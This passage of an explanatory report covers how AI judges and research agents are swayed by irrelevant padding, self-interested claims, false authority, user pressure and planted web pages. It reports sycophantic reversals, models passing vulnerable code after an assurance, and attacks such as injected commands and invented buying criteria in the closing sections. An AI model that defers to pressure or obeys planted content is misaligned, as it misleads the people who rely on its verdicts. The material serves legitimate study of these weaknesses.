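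It is unclear how many of these verdicts were wrong. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence shows that this is false for healthy people, but it includes a caution about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted", which many careful readers would accept, but the dataset's label is "conflicting". When two people reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu, one thought that three should keep the "conflicting" label and the other thought that two should, but they chose none of the same claims. Xu therefore treats every rate as a measure of disagreement with the dataset, not of proven error. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable, because both used the same claims and labels. Judges picked a side 15 to 38 percentage points more often when the instructions were shortened, so how often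 a judge labels the evidence as mixed depends heavily on how its operator describes that option.

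## Can irrelevant material weaken good evidence?

A supplier that can't leave out its third plant's accident log can still surround it with sixty pages of training certificates. Psychology research gives some reason to expect this to work on people. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a "dilution effect". As Peters and Rothbart summarise it in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, people made weaker predictions about someone when they read irrelevant details alongside useful information. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* adds that even weak evidence *for* a claim can lower people's belief in it when it accompanies strong evidence, which suggests that people average their evidence rather than add it up.

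### Averaging instead of adding

Suppose the accident log is nine times as likely if the supplier is unsafe as if it is safe. A judge that starts at even odds should then put the chance that the supplier is unsafe at 90%. Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the accident log contributes ln 9, or about 2.2, and an irrelevant certificate contributes 0. Adding two such certificates to the file leaves the total at 2.2 and the probability at 90%.

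A judge that averages the log-odds of three items divides the total of 2.2 by three and gets 0.73, which corresponds to odds of about 2.1 to 1, or a probability of 68%. With sixty certificates, the probability falls to 51%.

A judge that averages evidence also penalises honest people for including weaker supporting points. If the second item in the file supported the same conclusion with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the judge's answer should rise from 90% to 93%, but averaging lowers it to 79%.

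Averaging only pulls a judge back towards its prior, so padding could turn "high risk" into "unclear", but it would produce "low risk" only if that was already the judge's prior.

### How general is the effect in people?

Experiments that gave people evidence one piece at a time have had conflicting results. In studies with urns of known contents, Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that neutral samples pulled estimates towards 50%, whereas LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people largely ignored them. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) describes both studies and reports a new experiment with 379 people.

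Some participants read a story about a series of thefts with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, a clue named the guilty suspect with probability 45%, the innocent one with probability 30%, and neither with probability 25%. Participants knew these figures, so they could work out that a clue naming a suspect had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and that a clue naming neither had a ratio of 1 and was therefore uninformative. Their estimates still moved by an average of 14 percentage points after a clue naming neither. The average was 5 points in a version that replaced these clues with a message saying there was no new information, and 10 points in a version that used coloured balls instead of a story.

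After an irrelevant clue, many people went back to exactly 50%, whatever they had believed before. If three more clues point to one suspect than to the other, that suspect is 77% likely to be guilty, and an irrelevant clue should not change that. A rule that resets to 50% after every irrelevant clue best described 37% of participants in the story version, but only 9% of those who saw the no-information message. Resetting does more damage than averaging because it discards all the earlier evidence at once.

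In other experiments, people may have had better reasons to react to the added details. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the fact that people usually tell each other things because they are relevant. Peters and Rothbart found that details can weaken a prediction by making someone seem a less typical member of a group, and that more typical details can remove or reverse the effect. These explanations fit the theft experiment less well, because its participants knew the probabilities.

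### Do models average their evidence?

A model can do worse on a padded file for reasons other than dilution. In dilution, it reads the accident log but gives it too little weight. It may instead overlook the log entirely. Or its answers may be unstable, so that any added text can change them in either direction. A fall in accuracy doesn't show which of these problems occurred.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, measured the direction of the change. They used 15 medical scoring systems. One of these, for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk, so an 80-year-old with heart failure is at high risk whatever the missing answers are. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke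 history are unknown, could score anywhere from 1 to 4, so nobody can decide the case yet.

Each model saw one decidable and one undecidable case and had to pick the decidable one. The researchers then added a few words to one of the cases, either an irrelevant detail such as a drug allergy or a relevant finding that didn't change whether the case was decidable. These are the error rates of three of the five models with reasoning switched off:

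| Text added | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 43% | 34% |
| Irrelevant, to the decidable case | 48% | 56% | 54% |
| Irrelevant, to the undecidable case | 27% | 39% | 18% |
| Relevant, to the decidable case | 23% | 36% | 23% |
| Relevant, to the undecidable case | 53% | 53% | 49% |

In all five models, the irrelevant words made a case look less settled, while the relevant finding made it look more settled, even when it wasn't. With reasoning on, the effect of the irrelevant words mostly disappeared, but the effect of the relevant finding stayed substantial in every model except GPT-5.5.

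The first effect resembles dilution, but the models were judging whether there was enough evidence, not what it showed. Forcing them to choose between two cases may also have magnified a slight preference. If the results carry over to suppliers, padding would make a model more likely to ask for more information, while a relevant but inconclusive detail would make it more willing to reach a verdict. A supplier with something to hide would usually prefer that the model reach a verdict.

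Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found something closer to averaging. They measured how probable a model considered each possible answer, then showed it a message from a tool or user that proposed one. They describe the result with this formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^*w* × boost

The boost applies only to the proposed answer, and *w* is the weight the model gives to its earlier view. A judge that follows Bayes' rule has a *w* of 1, but all nine models measured had values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Suppose a model gives answer A nine times the probability of answer B, and a message proposes C. The ratio of A to B should normally stay at 9, but with a *w* of 0.4 it falls to 2.4. The message reduced the weight of the model's earlier view, but it also proposed an answer, so this doesn't show that irrelevant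 text would have the same effect.

At least two recent models can combine evidence correctly when given the numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt explained how much reports from the same source depended on each other. When the reports were independent, the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol almost exactly matched the correct probabilities. If six independent reports agree and the judge starts at even odds, the correct answer is 98%, while averaging would give 65%. The test included no irrelevant reports, but it suggests that these two models probably don't average evidence as a general habit.

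Repeating evidence can make it seem stronger, the opposite of dilution. If one report justifies 65% confidence, three copies of it still justify only 65%, but a judge that treats them as independent will say 86%. An instruction to count each source only once improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were copies and worsened them when the reports were independent, which suggests that the model had been giving copies too much weight. A supplier that mentions the same favourable inspection on every page may therefore strengthen its case.

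### Overlooking a fact in a long file

The certificates might also work by hiding the accident log. *Lost in the Middle*, published in 2024, found that models used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of a long text, and worst when it was in the middle.

More recently, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested AI judges that looked for errors in a text by comparing it with its source. Burying the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors they found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. In another of the paper's experiments, providing the source at all raised that share by 32 points. On these figures, a supplier would gain much more by leaving the accident log out than by burying it. The comparison is only rough, because a judge can dismiss unrelated documents more easily than sixty pages about the same firm's safety training.

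Irrelevant documents did more harm when the right one was missing. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 32% and 45% of questions correctly without any documents, but only 20% each with irrelevant ones. These documents contained no good evidence to dilute, so perhaps the models tried to answer from them and neglected what they already knew.

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) padded 100 law exam questions with descriptions of beautiful scenery. They put 10 or 30 sentences before and after each question, or inserted two after each sentence within it except the last. Accuracy generally fell in the three models they tested (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), and the models' ranking changed. But these are small, older models, and with 100 questions a drop of a few points could be chance. Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks to make the question harder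 to pick out, which may have contributed to the errors. They present the test as a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it.

### What the arithmetic tests were measuring

Much of the early evidence on distraction came from school arithmetic. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant information in a problem could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Some later models had the same weakness. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details, each containing a number, lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20% on a set of 60 problems.

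*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of the extra words from that of the numbers in them. Filler without digits made no measurable difference. Filler with a number lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and a clause that used the same number in a way that seemed to matter lowered it by about 10. So the main danger in these problems was a number that the model might mistakenly use. A model can misjudge relevance in this way without giving the real evidence less weight.

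### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Stronger models' average accuracy often changes little when researchers add filler, but this can be misleading. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, using ten different fillers, and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting.

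Suppose the filler lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 40% on one question and raises it from 40% to 80% on another. The average doesn't change, although both questions shifted by 40 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated "instability", the average size of the shift regardless of direction, and the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions. They subtracted an estimate of what chance alone would produce. These are some of the less stable results, in percentage points:

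| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA (graduate science) | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The average is not always stable either. Gemini's rose by 8.5 points. Dilution explains these results poorly, because it should weaken a model's evidence generally, not help with some questions and hurt with others. Even ten tokens of filler had some effect. A model's results tended to shift more on questions it was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict the direction of the shift. The affected questions also differed between models, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero.

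*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu et al., 2026) also found instability in medical diagnosis. In its 1,050 benchmark cases, findings arrive one at a time, and a model must either wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers inserted either a repeated finding or clinically irrelevant text. Neither adds information, so the model's next response should be the same after both, but it differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons across nine models. This comparison doesn't show which insertion changed the response, or whether the real findings lost any weight. Reordering the early findings also changed 29% to 53% of final outcomes.

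Added material did more predictable damage when it suggested a particular diagnosis. In 318 of the cases, the team added a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis either weakly or strongly. The strong version raised the models' belief in that diagnosis and lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one.

### What could an attacker do with filler?

Very little of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks. Most of the researchers chose filler because it was neutral, whereas an attacker would choose whatever worked. Zhang and colleagues mention one study closer to a real attack, in which an automated search found distracting additions that greatly reduced performance. Such a search normally needs many attempts on the target model or a similar one. A supplier that doesn't know which model the buyer uses can't rely on filler tuned to another model, and would probably do better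 by presenting evidence selectively or crowding other pages out of the search results.

Padding could still help someone who only needs a delay, such as a supplier whose contract renews automatically unless the buyer objects. Albertazzi and colleagues simulated this kind of delay using the reset rates from their experiment. Reaching 90% confidence took a median of 39 rounds with irrelevant clues in the story and 28 when a no-information message replaced them.

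## How much can an interested party or a claimed authority sway the verdict?

A supplier writes much of its own safety file, and a programmer writes the notes that explain a code change to the reviewer. In such cases the party being judged is also a source of information, so the model has to decide how far to trust it.

A supplier's claim that a government inspector praised its plants deserves less weight than the inspector's own report, because the supplier may have made it up. Suppose 60% of safe suppliers and 20% of unsafe ones have received such praise, and all of them mention it. If no supplier invents praise, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a buyer's estimate that the supplier is safe from 50% to 75%. If half of the suppliers without praise invent it, 80% of safe suppliers and 60% of unsafe ones make the claim. The ratio then falls to 1.33, and the estimate should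 rise only to 57%. If all the suppliers without praise invent it, the claim is no evidence of safety, however eminent the inspector is.

### Invented medical claims from three kinds of source

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false claims that seem to come from different sources. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical collections and had a language model write one sentence supporting each option. The sentences for the wrong options were false. Some gave no source, some reported what the patient believed, and some cited an authority such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure.

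The team ran 11 model configurations on each question alone, then again with one false sentence supporting a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that were correct at first, 51.5% flipped. General instability can't explain most of these flips, because about 88% went to the option that the false sentence supported, and the questions had more than four wrong options on average.

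Higher accuracy on medical questions didn't reliably make a model harder to sway. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest accuracy on the original questions (83.5%) but abandoned 65% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning was almost as accurate (81.3%) and abandoned 36%.

The flip rates also depended on the apparent source:

| Model | No stated source | Patient | Authority |
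|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 55% | 6% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium reasoning) | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 85% | 14% | 94% |
| MedGemma 27B (a medical model) | 75% | 38% | 81% |
| Average of all 11 configurations | 65% | 19% | 70% |

Citing an authority added only about 4 percentage points to the effect of a bare assertion, and it made the false claim less effective with GPT-5.4 and Claude at these settings. Attributing the claim to a patient made a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues found much the same pattern when they swapped the sources on a smaller set of questions, so it doesn't arise because the authority claims were paired with harder questions.

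A bare assertion may work so well because the facts in an exam question are normally meant to be taken as true, and a sentence with no source looks like one more of them. The low rate for patients is less impressive than it seems, because every patient claim in the benchmark was false. A model that ignored patients altogether would have done perfectly on those questions, but it would judge real cases poorly, since the patient is often the best source on symptoms and history.

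The models were most vulnerable to false claims about the rules for deciding, which they could check only against their own memory. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to use the standard treatment, flipped 64% of correct answers, and false numerical thresholds flipped 61%. Playing up an irrelevant detail of the case flipped only 21%.

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked 89 of the altered questions. They judged that the original answer was still the best one in 84% of cases and that the added sentence was clearly false in 73%. Some of the flips may therefore have been defensible, but too few to explain a flip rate of half. The panel also found that 38% of the models' answers to these questions were wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. This figure can't be used to estimate how often misled models give dangerous answers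 in general, because at least 84% of the answers in this sample were wrong, well above the same models' error rate on the full benchmark.

#### Adding the truth

In another condition, the added text contained a true sentence supporting the right answer and false sentences supporting all the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. But 18.7% of initially correct answers flipped to wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Corrections to initially wrong answers offset nearly all of that loss. The flip rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning to 52% for MedGemma.

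This condition changed two things at once, so supplying the truth may not be what removed most of the damage. The false sentences also contradicted one another as well as the truth, which gave the model an obvious reason to distrust them. A supplier's file gives a model no such reason, because all of its claims support the same conclusion.

All the misleading sentences in *MedMisBench* were fabrications, unlike the true but selective figures in the supplier's file.

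### Telling a reviewer that the code is safe

An assurance can also come from whoever sets the task. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models whether files from open-source projects contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Of the 497 files, 247 had a known vulnerability and 250 were repaired versions. Each model judged every file under five prompts. One was neutral, two suggested that the code was flawed, and two suggested that it was secure, with one weak and one strong version of each suggestion. The strongest assurance stated that the code was free of a specific type of vulnerability.

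| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: strong assurance | Repaired files passed: neutral | Repaired files passed: strong assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
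| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate collapsed, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a statistically insignificant 6.9 points. A mild suggestion that the code was secure had much less effect, lowering detection by less than 2 points in four of the models, though by 23 points in GPT-4o-mini and 54 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini passed only 3.2% of the repaired files, so it was calling nearly every file vulnerable. The assurance led it to call nearly every file safe. It barely distinguished vulnerable files from repaired ones under either prompt, so the collapse mainly reflects how the framing changed its readiness to flag a file.

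The high detection rates under the neutral prompt also overstate what the models found. Alexopoulos and colleagues report that between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the explanations for correct detections described something other than the actual flaw. But some alarms about repaired files were justified. In a sample of 240, a quarter identified a different, real bug.

The assurance in this experiment was part of the reviewer's instructions, which normally come from the operator. A model has better reason to believe an operator than the code's author, so the table doesn't show how much the same assurance would sway the reviewer if it came from the author. In a separate test of two real review tools, descriptions submitted with the code got most of the vulnerable changes approved, but bare claims of authority did not help.

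### Persuading graders and fact-checkers

Persuasion should have little effect on the grading of a mathematical solution, because everything the grader needs is on the page. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 problems from each of six collections and generated solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen AI judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive remark. The seven kinds of remark included flattery, an appeal to pity, a claim that an expert had checked the work, and a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before.

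The effects were small. Among the four judges with detailed results, the largest was an 8% rise, from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5 Turbo read that its past judgments supported the solution. Claims of expert approval raised scores by an average of 2.5%, according to the paper, but that average leaves out every case in which the score fell. With those cases included, the average rise for the same four judges is about 1.5%, or roughly 0.05 points.

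The remarks lowered GPT-4o's scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of remark and collection. Claims that most people agreed with a solution lowered them every time, by 2.6% to 6.5%. Combining two kinds of remark worked better on Qwen2.5 14B, raising its scores by up to 10.6%. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score differently.

Persuasive wording had larger effects on automated fact-checkers, but mostly not in the direction a liar would want. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a model reword true and false claims using 15 persuasion techniques. They tested three small models trained for fact-checking on two collections of claims about facts in Wikipedia. One of these models, RoBERTa, was 94% accurate on the simpler collection when given the correct evidence. Its accuracy fell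 to 76% when the claims were reworded with a randomly chosen technique.

Most of the new errors were rejections of true claims. Among claims that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, the rewording led it to accept 7% of the false ones and reject 39% of the true ones. On the harder collection, the figures were 4% and 45%. Picking a technique at random would therefore do little to help someone promote a false claim, but using rhetoric might cause many of an honest writer's true claims to be rejected.

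Someone who could test all 15 versions on the checker and keep the best one would do far better. RoBERTa then accepted 76% of the false claims in the simpler collection and 43% in the harder one. This is a worst case because it requires access to the checker's responses, but a person preparing a document for a widely available model often has that access.

Appeals to authority were much less effective when RoBERTa had evidence. Without evidence, it accepted 35% and 40% of the false claims that appealed to authority, depending on the collection. With evidence, it accepted 7% and 4%. Evidence helped less against vagueness. RoBERTa still accepted 38% and 15% of false claims in which precise details had been replaced with approximate ones.

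Some of those may not be errors, because a vaguer version of a false claim can be closer to the truth. Leite and colleagues kept only techniques that preserved the original verdict in more than 80% of a checked sample, and fewer than 1.5% of the remaining claims switched from true to false or the reverse. But some claims may have become impossible to verify, and the fact-checkers could only answer "true" or "false". It can also be reasonable to reject a true claim that someone has padded with unsupported rhetoric.

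### AI judges and skilled advocates

In court, interested parties are supposed to influence the verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how much they do when the judge is a language model. Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so that neither side was plainly right.

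Four models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side, always by different advocates. Because each advocate argued either side at random, a judge that looked only at the merits of the case would let every advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that:

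persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

The score runs from 0 to 0.5. If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, it is 50/200, or 0.25.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, the range was 63% to just over 90%. According to Scottish Legal News, the researchers see a risk to access to justice if AI decision-makers favour parties who can afford better lawyers or better AI tools.

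A low persuadability score is not necessarily a good sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score in the basic version of the experiment, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, it changed its decision in 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. It resisted the stronger advocate mainly because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger. Reversing the order changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions.

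A high score isn't necessarily bad either, because a stronger advocate may win by making better points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates were winning because they made points the weaker ones missed, the summary should have narrowed the gap. It did in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but only slightly, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judges, with only one side given the summary. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, again by small margins. Legal content therefore has some influence on these judges, but the results don't show how much of the stronger advocates' advantage comes from style.

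### Giving way to a person or to an argument

A user who dislikes a model's answer can try to change it by objecting. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whatever the evidence. But changing an answer after an objection isn't always sycophantic, because the objection may contain a good argument, and even a bare "Are you sure?" can carry some information.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users question half of its wrong answers but only a fifth of its right ones. A challenge therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Those odds fall from 4:1 to 1.6:1, a probability of about 62%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the same user repeats the challenge without adding anything, the model's confidence should barely change.

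*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested how user pressure affected models' judgments of 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, in which experts state how confident they are in each finding. Nineteen open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, had to choose the experts' confidence level from four options. In some versions, the user stated a wrong level as a personal belief, questioned the correct level, or said that leading scientists disagreed with it. The researchers also varied how much of the report's supporting text the model could read.

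Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right level 52.9% of the time when the user expressed no view and 4.3% when the user cited scientists. The model deferred almost completely, though some deference is reasonable for a model that is wrong nearly half the time. Under the same pressure, a description of the evidence raised its accuracy to 38.1%. Adding the experts' explanation of their confidence raised it only to 58.6%, even though that explanation uses the report's standard confidence terms and so often comes close to stating the answer.

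The kinds of pressure that changed answers varied by model. In the Llama 3 family, citing scientists lowered accuracy only from 31.8% to 28.3%, while questioning the right answer lowered it to 14.7%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models were poor at identifying the right level to begin with. In some families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, adding the report's account of research gaps made models more likely to side with the user. They may have treated the report's acknowledged uncertainty as a reason to accept the user's objection, even though it didn't support that objection.

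The user was wrong in all these pressured conversations, so a model that always contradicted users would have looked robust. A fuller test would include users who object correctly and count how often the model moves towards the truth as well as away from it.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) introduced PPT-Bench, which uses philosophical arguments to pressure models. Its 90 questions first establish a model's position, for example that it has a stable commitment to avoiding harm. They then confront it with an argument that nothing can be known for certain, that values have no objective basis, that the model's reasoning has no special authority, or that it has no lasting self. GPT-4o scored whether the model held its position, gave way in part or gave way completely.

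Across eight model configurations, the share of answers in which the model at least partly gave way ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B. Models completely reversed their position in only 1.1% to 12.2% of answers. An argument that no claim can be certain applies equally to true and false claims, so it gives a model no reason to switch from one to the other. But it might well lead a thoughtful person to add a qualification, and the scoring counts hedging as partly giving way. Two people who rated 30 of the answers agreed only 70% of the time on whether the model had given way at all. The partial cases, which make up most of the overall rates, are therefore weak evidence of sycophancy.

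Au and Noronha also continued the conversation with four of the models, adding an argument from another philosopher and asking whether the model would now revise its position. Llama 3.3 70B moved back towards its original position in 47% of cases and further away in 11%. Nemotron, the steadiest model after a single challenge, moved back in 12% and further away in 32%. It had given way in only about 24% of these cases, so there were fewer in which it could move back, but its steadiness after the first challenge didn't guarantee that it would resist further argument.

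Suttle and Lillis came closest to separating the person from the argument. They first asked each judge to decide a case from the facts alone. They then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result in two ways: in a fresh prompt with no mention of the earlier decision, and as the user's reply to that decision. The argument was the same, so any difference comes from the conversation around it. These are the shares of trials in which some of the judges changed their decision:

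| Judge | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument as a reply to the judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (no reasoning) | 29% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger reasoning budget) | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger reasoning budget) | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 76% | 59% |

All four Claude set-ups changed their decisions more often when a user presented the argument as a reply than when it appeared in a fresh prompt, by 31 to 59 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which seems right, because the reply added no legal reason. DeepSeek-chat changed its decisions less often when the argument came as a reply, apparently because it anchored on its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Gemini's 7% rate of changed decisions is about what one would expect from chance,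 since it also departed from its usual decision 8% of the time when it read no argument.

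## What happens when an AI agent researches or shops on the open web?

Suppose the purchasing manager has no supplier files and asks an AI agent which supplier of machine parts to choose. The agent splits the question into smaller ones, such as who sells these parts and what buyers complain about, and turns them into search queries. It reads some of the results, takes notes, and writes new queries about whatever is still unclear. After several rounds, it combines its notes into a report with a recommendation and citations. Products that work this way, such as OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research, can read hundreds of pages for one report.

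A supplier can influence this process without access to the agent, by publishing a page or commenting on someone else's. The page can slant the evidence, as the supplier's file did. It can also change what the agent looks for next, because the agent bases later queries on what it has already read. If the agent reads early on that cheap bearings fail in cold weather, it may spend its next round of searches on cold-weather tests, and a supplier that has published such tests will look good.

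*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a review from Peking University, covers 34 security studies of such systems. Only nine dealt with the planning step, in which the agent decides what to look up. None of the 34 tested planted content from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. Eleven used the live web, but those about deep research examined other problems, such as jailbreaks and invented references. Researchers have an ethical reason not to plant false pages on the live web, since the pages could mislead real people. Most of the figures below therefore come from simulations.

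### Changing the criteria

Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment on a small artificial web with five invented products in each of 20 categories, such as portable power stations. In each category, the best product led on three of four ordinary buying criteria, and the attacker's product ranked third overall. An agent searched in three rounds and then named its top pick.

The attacker could add three pages but didn't know what the agent would search for. In one condition, the pages praised the attacker's product, using the statistics and expert quotations that are supposed to work well in AI search. In another, the same pages also contained a command for AI assistants to recommend the product. In the last condition, a buying guide gave the usual recommendations but added that reviewers overlook a measure that the researchers had made up. The guide didn't mention the attacker's product,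 but the other two pages, which were about the measure, reported that the product did very well on it.

These are the results for three models, with 100 runs behind each figure. The number of ordinary pages is per kind of product:

| Attacker's pages | Attacker's product picked, 18 ordinary pages | Attacker's product picked, 6 ordinary pages | Best product picked, 18 ordinary pages | Best product picked, 6 ordinary pages |
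|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Praise | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Praise and a command | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The praise failed even though the agents read it in every run and nearly always cited it, because the other pages contradicted it and the agents followed the majority. Nobody else had written about the invented criterion, so nothing contradicted the pages about it.

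Suppose an agent is comparing two suppliers. On the usual criteria, supplier A averages 8 out of 10 and supplier B averages 7. If B claims to deserve a 9, every independent review that gives it a 7 is evidence against the claim. B can instead introduce a new criterion on which it scores 10 and A scores 4. If the agent gives that criterion a fifth of the total weight, A's score falls to 7.2 and B's rises to 7.6. B wins whenever the new criterion's weight exceeds one seventh, even if no one disputes the original scores.

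A product's success on a criterion its seller chose is poor evidence of quality, because the seller can invent a test the product will pass. This is like the three-passes example, where the seller could run ten tests and show the best three. But an agent can't ignore all new criteria, because a single page may be the first to point out a real problem, such as a battery that overheats. The agent has to ask who proposed the criterion and why it should matter.

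The models differed in how well they did this. When there were few ordinary pages, Qwen3.8-Flash picked the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the invented criterion in every report but rarely based its ranking on it. A test that only checked whether planted material appeared in the report would have missed this difference.

The agents often helped the attack by searching for the invented criterion, which they did in 72% of runs with many ordinary pages and 88% of runs with few. When Luo and colleagues allowed two of the models only one round of searching, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

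Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker, who supplied three of the nine pages about that kind of product. The models had their reasoning switched off, and the search engine used simple keyword matching. The products were also invented, so the models couldn't already know anything about them. Luo and colleagues present the results as proof that the attack can work, not as an estimate of how often it would work on real products.

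### Planted safety warnings

An agent may also reject an option for failing a single criterion. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted reviews in which a customer reported a serious hazard at competing firms, such as a lapsed safety certificate, and recommended the attacker's firm instead. They used ten kinds of travel service, from diving centres to taxi drivers, and asked 50 questions about each. In the main tests, a quarter of the reviews on the page were the attacker's.

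Without planted reviews, the models recommended the attacker's firm in 0.7% of cases. The rate rose to 60.4% when planted reviews warned of a hazard, but only to 8.2% when they accused the competitors of unethical conduct and 6.8% when they simply praised the attacker's firm. When the hazard reviews worked, the models had usually ruled out the competitors.

This caution is somewhat reasonable, because if two diving centres look equally good, even a small chance that one has faulty equipment is reason enough to book the other. But the planted reviews all recommended the same competitor, which the models should have treated as a sign that the reviews came from an interested party.

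Besides claims about hazards, reviews that named specific qualities on which the attacker's firm did better also worked. They succeeded in 74% to 88% of cases with five of the six models tested, and in 9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The models may have treated these qualities partly as new criteria if the ordinary reviews didn't mention them.

Injected commands succeeded in 66.0% of cases here, compared with at most 5% in the Peking University experiment. The two teams used different models, pages and commands, so neither figure is a good general estimate of how well commands work. The Peking University results show that an agent can resist a command and still adopt an invented criterion that a filter for commands would not catch.

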